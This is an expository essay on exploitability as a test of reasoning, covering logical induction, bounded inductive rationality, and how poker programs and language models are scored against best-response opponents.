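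## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Nobody can have fully coherent credences about mathematics without knowing all of it. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. But the definition of π determines the digit, so the only coherent credence is 1 or 0. A bettor who has worked out the digit can therefore take money from this person without risk.

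Banning inside information doesn't protect this person, because they could in principle have worked out everything the bettor knows. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this makes the Dutch book test implausibly strict, since a bettor can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the test by limiting the adversary's computing time and by counting a reasoner as exploitable only if the adversary's gains can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

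### The market and the traders

Every day, the reasoner posts a price between \$0 and \$1 for every claim in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a claim pays \$1 if the claim is true, so its price is the reasoner's credence. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of daily price lists a market, and require that a computer program be able to generate it.

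Meanwhile, a deductive process gradually settles claims by adding proved statements to a finite list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is any way of labeling every claim true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and labels everything on that day's list true. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

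A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day, based on that day's prices and all the earlier ones. It is efficient if the time it needs to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An efficient trader can compute for longer each successive day, but not long enough to search every possible proof of n characters, because the number of such proofs grows exponentially with n.

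Let V(n, w) be the trader's net worth on day n in world w. This is its cash, plus \$1 for each share it owns in a claim that is true in w, minus \$1 for each such share it has sold without owning. The trader exploits the market if there is some number b such that

V(n, w) ≥ −b for every day n and every world w plausible on day n,

but no number that V(n, w) never exceeds. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

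Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than \$5 and gains a certain 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. If the price of a bet on one digit of π moves to the right value once the deductive process reaches that digit, the bettor who knows the digit stops gaining and so doesn't exploit the market. A trader needs an efficient way of finding new mistakes to gain without limit.

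In other respects the definition is stricter than a test for guaranteed losses. The trader's gains need only be plausible, and they can come arbitrarily slowly. A trader that gains one cent on day 10, another on day 100, another on day 1,000 and so on exploits the market, even though its average gain per day shrinks toward zero.

### Why an unexploitable price must settle

Every price in a logical inductor converges, although the definition doesn't explicitly require it. To see why, suppose the price of some claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

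The trader has to limit its purchases. If it bought 10 shares at the first low, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third, its possible losses would grow without limit, and it wouldn't count as exploiting the market however much it earned. It also has to change its orders gradually as the price changes, for reasons explained below. Suppose, then, that it always holds between zero and one share. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents, and holds a full share if the price drops below 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents, and holds none if the price rises above 60.

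Every purchase is then at least 5 cents per share cheaper than 50 cents, and every sale at least 5 cents dearer. If S is the number of shares traded so far, counting both purchases and sales, and H is the number the trader holds now, its cash in dollars is at least

0.05 × S − 0.5 × H.

H is never more than 1, so the trader is never more than 50 cents in debt. Each full swing of the price, down and back up, adds two shares to S and therefore at least 10 cents to this minimum. Because the swings never end, the trader's cash grows without limit, and the value of any share it holds is never negative in any world. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a market with such a price isn't a logical inductor.

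The efficient traders include one for every pair of fractional thresholds, so at least one of them profits from any gap the price keeps crossing, even if nobody knows in advance where the price will swing.

Similar arguments show that the settled prices are coherent. If the price of a proved claim settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time. If two claims couldn't both be true, and their settled prices didn't add up to the price of "one or the other", a trader could make the usual Dutch book every day. A logical inductor therefore satisfies de Finetti's condition in the limit, though not necessarily on any particular day.

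### Why traders must respond gradually

The reasoner's prices depend on the orders traders are about to place, and those orders depend on the prices. This circularity causes trouble with claims about the market itself. One example is "The price of this claim today is below 50 cents", which logicians can express in arithmetic. The claim is true at any price below 50 cents and false at any other price. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would always gain at least 50 cents a share. With one such claim each day, it would exploit any market.

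This trader has the same advantage as the opponent in rock-paper-scissors who sees each throw a moment early. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude it by requiring each trader's orders to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't make an order jump. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

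Against traders like these, the reasoner can handle the paradoxical claims. If a new one appears each day, the prices get closer and closer to 50 cents, until no efficient trader can tell whether a price is above or below that. If the claims mention 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents.

The restriction excludes some realistic adversaries, since a real bettor can easily use a rule such as "buy below 50 cents". But without it, no reasoner could pass the test, so the test could not distinguish good reasoners from bad ones.

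### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

A logical inductor can learn to predict a pattern of provable claims before it has proofs of them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The claims "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, and running the program on input n proves the nth claim, though that may take centuries. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches \$1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. This is a stronger property than getting every theorem right in the limit, which a reasoner could do by pricing each claim at zero until a proof appeared.

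If the price kept falling short of \$1 by at least some fixed amount, say 5 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the program to finish and collect the dollar. It would never risk more than \$1 and would gain at least 5 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who in their telling came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

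Even if the reasoner has no idea which of the three outputs a given input will produce, its prices for "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" must come to add up to \$1 long before anyone can run the program. A trader can enforce this knowing only that exactly one of the three claims is true. Most methods of combining expert opinions require each expert to make predictions, but here a trader can contribute by noticing a single kind of inconsistency.

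When no efficient program can detect a pattern in a series of claims, their prices approach the fraction of those claims that are true. If distant digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits that haven't been computed yet.

Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. If the proportion of true claims among those the reasoner prices at about 80 cents settles down as the list grows, it settles at about 80 per cent. But the proportion may never settle. For example, claims might come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a batch are true if a particular distant digit of π, different for each batch, is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't work out the digits should price every claim at 50 cents. After a large batch of true claims, nearly all the claims it has priced at 50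 cents will have been true, so it will look badly calibrated.

Finally, a logical inductor never becomes certain of a claim that the deductive process can't settle. If the price of such a claim fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than \$1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. No proof ever rules out the worlds in which the claim is true, and in those worlds the trader's wealth has no limit. The trader might never be paid, so this argument works only because the definition counts plausible gains as well as guaranteed ones.

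The dogmatic forecaster, who is safe from every Dutch book, can fail this test. Suppose the forecaster is certain of a new mathematical claim each day from an easily generated list, and every claim is eventually refuted. A trader who sells one share in each day's claim at \$1 can't lose anything, and gains \$1 each time a claim is refuted.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve features of good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, most of which earlier writers had proposed. They designed the criterion to ensure only that a computer can do the reasoning and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice, but the criterion also implies the other ten features. This is probably the best evidence that resistance to exploitation matters for reasons unrelated to betting.

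### Building a logical inductor

A definition this demanding might have had no examples. Garrabrant and colleagues prove otherwise by constructing one in four steps.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a computer program and a time limit that is a polynomial in n. On day n it runs the program for the permitted time. If the program hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, that trader does nothing. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
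2. **Cap their losses.** For every trader and every whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds all the copies together into a single firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins only on day k, so the firm's orders are always computable. The weights limit the firm's total possible loss to \$2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the firm.
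4. **Find prices at which the firm can't gain.** The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm makes almost nothing in any world.

The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The function here takes a list of prices and adds to each price the number of shares the firm would order at those prices, keeping the result between \$0 and \$1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, the function leaves some list of prices unchanged. If the firm orders 3 × (0.6 − price) shares of a claim, for example, the unchanged price is 60 cents, where the firm orders nothing. At the fixed point, the firm can be buying a claim only if its price is \$1 and selling only if its price is \$0, and neither trade can make a profit.

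A computer can't always find the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The firm therefore gains less than \$1 in total, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

The same figures limit what each trader can win. The firm loses at most \$2 on its other copies and always gains less than \$1 overall, so a trader in place k that always risks less than b dollars after joining wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the hundredth trader on the list always risks less than a dollar, its limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

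### Why no finite record can fail the test

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, its owner could set every price to zero on day 23, and it would still qualify, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one day's mistakes. A million days of prices, whether absurd or perfect, therefore cannot show whether a system is a logical inductor.

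So no amount of observation can show whether a system satisfies the criterion. We can only establish that a system is a logical inductor by proving it from the system's program, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for theirs. By contrast, a language model's arbitrage profit can be calculated from 14 answers about a single stock.

No program can calculate, for every claim and margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price must be within that margin of \$1 if the claim is provable. If a program could, anyone could find out whether a claim was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price was still too low. If the claim were provable, the first search would succeed. Otherwise the price would settle somewhere below \$1, and the second search would succeed once it tried a small enough margin. But logicians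 have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every claim in arithmetic.

The known algorithm is also extremely slow, because it searches through lists of prices by brute force and simulates more and more traders. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's ideal method, but its basic approach of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones is common in machine learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two missing pieces that a more useful theory would have to supply: an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and workable estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

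A designer can reduce the computation required by choosing weaker adversaries, since the framework doesn't depend on polynomial time. A reasoner that only has to withstand traders limited to n² steps can run faster, though it will miss patterns that take longer to detect. The main difficulty is that the criterion would still concern only the infinite long run.

### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't decide what to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that makes a series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, one option's reward might be an extremely distant binary digit of π, while the other's is 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit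 and choose the better option, but an agent that can't do the calculation should take the 0.6.

In place of traders, this theory has hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent keeps testing it by taking the options it recommends, and over those tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

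Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new distant digit of π and a sure amount x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. This promise always holds, so the agent can estimate less than x in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than a half. If the digits are unpredictable, its recommendations earn a half on average, so the agent can't keep estimating less than that promise either. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of x and a half, and by the first condition its rewards must match them on average. It can do this only by choosing the digit when x is below a half and the sure amount when x is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

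More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option in each round that pays at least some amount, the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. Unlike criteria based on regret, this one requires no assumption about what the agent would have received from options it didn't take.

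This immunity is limited because the agent is designed to maximize its reward in the current round regardless of what follows. Suppose an adversary offers a choice between 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent takes 0.6, the next ten rounds offer at most 0.1. If it takes 0.5, they all offer 0.5. Then the choice repeats. The agent learns to take 0.6 and averages about 0.15 per round, when it could have averaged 0.5. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent's reward only with the options available in each round. But money pumps work through a series of choices, and an adversary who controls which choices come next can still do this agent a lot of harm.

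### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, or all its money if it has less. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much runs out of money, while one whose rewards are at least as large as it predicts never loses any. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has run out of money eventually gets another chance.

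The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's upcoming choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never get evidence against the hypothesis. The agent therefore has no guarantee against adversaries with as much computing power as it has.

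Like logical induction, the criterion concerns only the long run, so a finite number of bad rounds doesn't affect it. But if the designer chooses the allowances well, the auction can provide guarantees after a finite number of rounds. Suppose hypothesis i receives 1/(i²√n) in round n. This meets the requirements of Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, because each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity while the average paid out per round shrinks to zero.

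Now suppose the tenth hypothesis promises a reward of 0.5 in every round, and following it always earns that much. After about 660 rounds its allowances alone can cover its bid, so the agent's estimate never falls below 0.5 again. The agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more, in total, than the allowances paid out, which come to about 327 after 10,000 rounds. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.43 after 10,000 rounds and, by the same calculation, at least 0.496 after a million.

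Observing an average of only 0.40 after 10,000 rounds would show that the program wasn't running this auction correctly. But the guarantee weakens quickly for hypotheses further down the list. For the thousandth hypothesis, the allowances take more than 60 billion rounds to cover the same bid, so within a realistic time the guarantee is useful only for hypotheses near the top of the list.

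## Exploitability scores for poker programs

A hand of poker ends after a few bets, so researchers can define a poker program's exploitability without considering an infinite future. It is the average amount per hand that the program loses to its best response, the opposing strategy that wins the most against it, compared with the result of perfect play from the same seat. Calculating this number can be impossibly slow because one popular form of poker has more decision points than the universe has atoms.

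Most of the research concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Before each hand, the dealer makes a forced bet, the small blind, and the other player makes one twice as large, the big blind. Each player gets two private cards. Five public cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Calling when there is no bet to match is checking. If neither player folds, the better hand wins the pot. The players swap seats after every hand. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to everything they have.

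### The shortfall against a best response

Let u₁(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, and let v₁ be what the first player wins on average when both play an equilibrium. The exploitability of x in the first seat is

ε₁(x) = v₁ − min over y of u₁(x, y).

The term v₁ is there because some seats are worse than others, and a player isn't to blame for a bad seat.

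Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck, is small enough to work through by hand. Each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. The first player either bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can bet, and the first player then calls or folds. If both players pass, the higher card wins.

A cautious first player might bet and call only with the king. The opponent's best response is to fold whenever this player bets and to bet whenever the player passes. The cautious player then wins one chip with the king and loses one chip with either of the other cards, for an average loss of 1/3 of a chip. Perfect play from this seat loses an average of 1/18 of a chip, because acting first is a disadvantage. The exploitability is the difference, 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18, or about 0.28 chips per hand. The player loses this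 much because they never bluff, so every bet reveals the king and every pass reveals a weaker card.

In large games nobody knows v₁ exactly, but if the players keep swapping seats, one seat's advantage cancels the other's disadvantage. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, therefore score an agent that uses x in the first seat and z in the second by

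ε = ½ · [max over y of u₂(x, y) + max over y of u₁(y, z)],

where u₂ is the second player's average winnings. This is the average of what the best responses win in the two seats.

Exploitability is usually measured in mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable winning margin, and that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of losing 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind. A program that scores above 750 would do better against its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

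The adversary has to raise to win the full 750. An adversary that can only fold or call wins 250, because an always-folding player in the big blind never faces a bet to fold to. Both players then check until the end, and each wins as often as it loses.

### Exact scores for limit hold'em

To find a best response, researchers work backward from the end of the hand. They use the program's strategy to calculate how likely it was to bet as it did with each set of cards it might hold, and then use these probabilities to calculate the adversary's average result with each set of cards. At each earlier turn, the adversary takes the action with the highest average. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so a computer that examined three billion of them every second would need about ten years.

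Johanson and colleagues noticed that most of this work is repetition. The probability that the program took certain actions with a given hand doesn't depend on the adversary's private cards, so they went through the public events only once and handled all of the adversary's possible hands, up to 1,326, together. The program's strategy then has to be looked up only once for all of them. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. At the end of a hand, they also sorted the possible holdings by strength instead of comparing every pair, which made that step 7.7 times faster.

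Researchers used about ten years of processor time in total to score the exploitability of more than three dozen poker strategies. The strategies came from simplified versions of the game that treat similar hands as the same. Finer simplifications generally produced less exploitable strategies, but these didn't always do better in tournaments.

In 2015 a team from the same university brought the score close to zero. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A program repeatedly plays against itself and, at every decision point, totals its regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there. It then takes actions with high regret more often. The average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the calculation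 ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. The final strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

Bowling and colleagues had set 1 mbb/g as the threshold for calling the game "essentially" solved. Someone who played the best response against the program for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over all these hands has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g. An adversary who wins 1 mbb/g on average would still have about a one-in-20 chance of being behind at the end, so a weakness this small has to be found by calculation.

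### Probing no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em, with the stakes used in computer competitions, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Until about 2016, the best programs solved a much smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game. Developers compared programs by playing them against each other. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the matches among the top three programs were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

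Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute for the best response, called local best response. This probe can look up the probability of every action the program might take with every hand, but it can't see the program's cards. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats the 1,225 pairs of cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
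2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program raises three times as often with two aces as with two fives, a raise makes the aces three times as likely relative to the fives.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance w of winning if nobody bets again. If the pot is P and calling costs c, then calling is worth w·P − (1 − w)·c, where folding is worth zero.
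4. For a raise of size a, it calculates the chance f that the program folds, and its own chance w′ of winning against the hands that the program would keep. The raise is worth f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a)].
5. It takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds in the last round, there is no bet to match, and the probe's hand beats 40 per cent of the hands the program might hold. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. Suppose also that the program would respond to a bet of 10 big blinds by folding every hand the probe beats and two-thirds of the rest. The program would then fold 80 per cent of the time and win the other 20 per cent, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 big blinds. The probe therefore bluffs, taking advantage of a program that folds too often.

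The probe follows the rules and sees only its own cards, so it can't win more on average than the best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error. The true exploitability may be much higher, since the probe looks only one action ahead.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta, both named Hyperborean, and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. With 97.5 per cent confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times what a player loses by always folding. Slumbot and Act1 had nearly tied in the competition, but the probe won up to 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1.

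Most of the loss came from grouping the cards. When the probe used only bet sizes that Hyperborean had prepared for, so no translation was needed, it still won more than 4,700 mbb/g. The researchers also tried a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in (everything the player has left). The probe won 2,403 mbb/g from it using 56 bet sizes.

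Giving the probe more options can make it weaker. It won only 619 mbb/g from the 2013 Hyperborean when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to check or call until the third round. The reason is easiest to see against an opponent who calls every bet. The best response waits for all the public cards and then goes all-in with the better half of its hands, winning three-quarters of these bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, it earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. The probe goes all-in as soon as it is the favorite, which is often too early, so it earns about 34 big blinds per hand, compared with 49 when it has to wait until the third round.

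### DeepStack under the same probe

Moravčík and colleagues developed DeepStack, a program that works out its strategy during play instead of preparing a complete one in advance. Each time it has to act, it solves the part of the game just ahead from the actual cards and bets, using a neural network to estimate what happens further on. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 mbb/g.

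Moravčík and colleagues then ran local best response against it. The table gives local best response's average winnings in mbb/g, with losses shown as negative numbers. "All cards" is the program that distinguishes every hand, and it played with half the usual stakes.

| What the probe may do | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | All cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
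| Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

The probe lost to DeepStack under every setting, so it gives a lower bound of only zero on DeepStack's exploitability, and that bound holds for any strategy when the players swap seats. A failed probe may prove little about how exploitable a program is. For example, the all-cards program beat the probe by 536 mbb/g when only the two prepared bet sizes were allowed, although a true best response limited to the same bets would have won 90 mbb/g against the program. With other bets allowed, the probe won thousands of mbb/g against it.

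Moravčík and colleagues accept that their experiments "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless", but the results do show that it lacks the large, simple weaknesses of the earlier programs. An upper bound on exploitability would have to come from theory, and they proved that their method's is less than k₁e + k₂/√T, where e is the neural network's largest error, T is the number of steps used to solve each situation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play as fast as a human, and the theorem doesn't cover that shortcut.

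### Training an opponent

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, a rule of thumb that suits poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced this rule with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The researchers kept the tested agent's strategy fixed, which made the agent part of the environment and beating it an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They then trained an attacker against it, using the search methods behind the strongest Go and chess programs.

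The neural-network attacker was first tested in games small enough to calculate a best response exactly. In Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting, it won 86 per cent of what a best response would win against random play. In Texas hold'em, it won 99 per cent of the maximum against random play, while local best response won 65 per cent. Against a player who always calls, the attacker won only 69 per cent of the maximum and local best response won 99 per cent, because the rule of thumb used by local best response exactly matches how that player behaves.

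A trained attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. The attacker beat a version of a chess program from early in the program's training but not later versions, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The same method did find a way to beat a strong Go program. The method is also slow. In Leduc hold'em, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds to compute, while the trained one took 150 seconds.

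Exact scores are still useful where they can be computed. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million decision points. Many researchers had believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information, and had designed special methods based on game theory. Over 7,000 training runs, the special methods did not outperform the ordinary ones.

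Rudolph and colleagues suggest that head-to-head results had helped to hide this. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the ranking depends on which opponents are included, and each research group had chosen its own. An exploitability score doesn't depend on that choice. They caution that four of their five games are similar and that they tested only one version of most of the special methods.

### Safe play and profitable play

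Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs, which would distinguish the two programs.

In poker, exploitability scores can rank a weaker player above a stronger one. Always folding scores 750 mbb/g, while Slumbot, which later won the competition in 2018, scores at least 4,020. But anyone can win the full 750 from the folding player by raising every hand, whereas winning thousands from Slumbot requires detailed knowledge of its strategy. A low score is therefore most useful to a player who expects opponents to study them.

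Equilibrium play can win less than half of what a best response would win from a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable Leduc poker strategy against a poorly trained program, and the strategy won about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won.

To win more, a player has to learn how the opponent plays. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* presents an algorithm that starts with a model in which the opponent plays an equilibrium, revises the model as it observes the opponent's actions, and plays a best response to the revised model. A best response to one opponent is usually exploitable by another, so this approach gives up some safety.

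A player can limit the risk by mixing the best response with equilibrium play. Suppose that against some weak opponent, equilibrium play wins g per hand and the best response wins G, but the best response could lose up to E per hand to a different opponent. A player who uses the best response on a random fraction q of hands and equilibrium play on the rest wins an average of g + q(G − g) per hand from the weak opponent and loses an average of at most qE per hand to any opponent. With E at 2,000 mbb/g, using the best response on one hand in ten gains a tenth of the extra profit and risks at most 200 mbb/g.

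A program may win more from weak opponents if it can recognize them. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that reads a record of all its earlier hands against the current opponent. Against a set of weak players in Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained without the record or the weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The new program also stayed close to equilibrium play against strong opponents. However, all the weak players followed fixed strategies, so the experiments don't show what would happen against an opponent who played badly on purpose and then changed strategy.

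### More than two players

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives the safety of equilibrium play as one reason to study two-player games with opposed interests. Adding a third player removes that safety, as a simple game shows.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. If two of them instead always choose heads, even without conspiring, the third player loses an average of \$1 per round by sticking to the same equilibrium strategy, because they pay \$2 whenever their coin lands tails.

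Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses a definition of exploitability that works for any number of players. It is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others stay the same:

ε(σ) = max over i and s of [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)],

where σ lists everyone's strategies, σ₋ᵢ lists those of everyone except player i, and s is an alternative strategy for player i. This scores the whole table, not a single player. In the coin game it is zero when all three toss coins, although any of them can lose \$1 per round if the other two change together.

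Equilibria are also much harder to find in these games. The regret method that nearly solved limit hold'em is not guaranteed to reach one with three players. Ganzfried tested it on a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards and found that the exploitability of its strategies fell quickly at first but later rose. A different method, which lowers the players' combined gains from changing strategy, improved more slowly but more steadily.

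### Language models at the poker table

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested language models at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent. The models got a text description of each situation and had no tools. These are some of the results from March 2026, adjusted for luck and converted to mbb/g:

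| Player | Average result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 |
| Always folding | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Random actions | −2,849 |

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them reliably. Models have clearly improved since GPT-4, and newer ones may well do better. Even GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by misjudging whether two cards were of the same suit.

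This opponent plays a fixed equilibrium strategy, which takes advantage of only some mistakes, so a loss to it does not measure exploitability. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. One is an action that loses money even against perfect play, such as folding a very strong hand. The other is a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely, such as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors, which loses nothing against an equilibrium player.

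The language models seem to make many mistakes of this second kind. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced a raise in the big blind, it reraised only with the very best hands. An observant opponent could fold to these reraises, much as the best response in Kuhn poker folds to the player who bets only with a king. Provost and colleagues consider the models "likely highly exploitable", but their benchmark doesn't measure how exploitable they are.

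Two of their other results suggest how far a program's exploitability could exceed its loss to GTO Wizard AI. Always folding has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g but lost only 646, presumably because an equilibrium player doesn't raise with every hand. The gap for Slumbot is far larger. It lost by 194 mbb/g in 2022, close to GPT-5.3's margin, but local best response had won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 version. A model's loss on the benchmark is therefore best treated as another lower bound on its exploitability, and possibly a very weak one.

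In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of older and smaller language models in Leduc and limit hold'em. The models relied on rules of thumb, misjudged the strength of their hands, and sometimes argued for one action and then took another. For instance, Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. Some of the larger models beat programs that don't aim for an equilibrium, but all of them lost to the regret-based program in Leduc hold'em. Each match lasted only 100 hands, so the individual results are unreliable. Dai and colleagues got much better play by training a model to consult a poker solver before acting.

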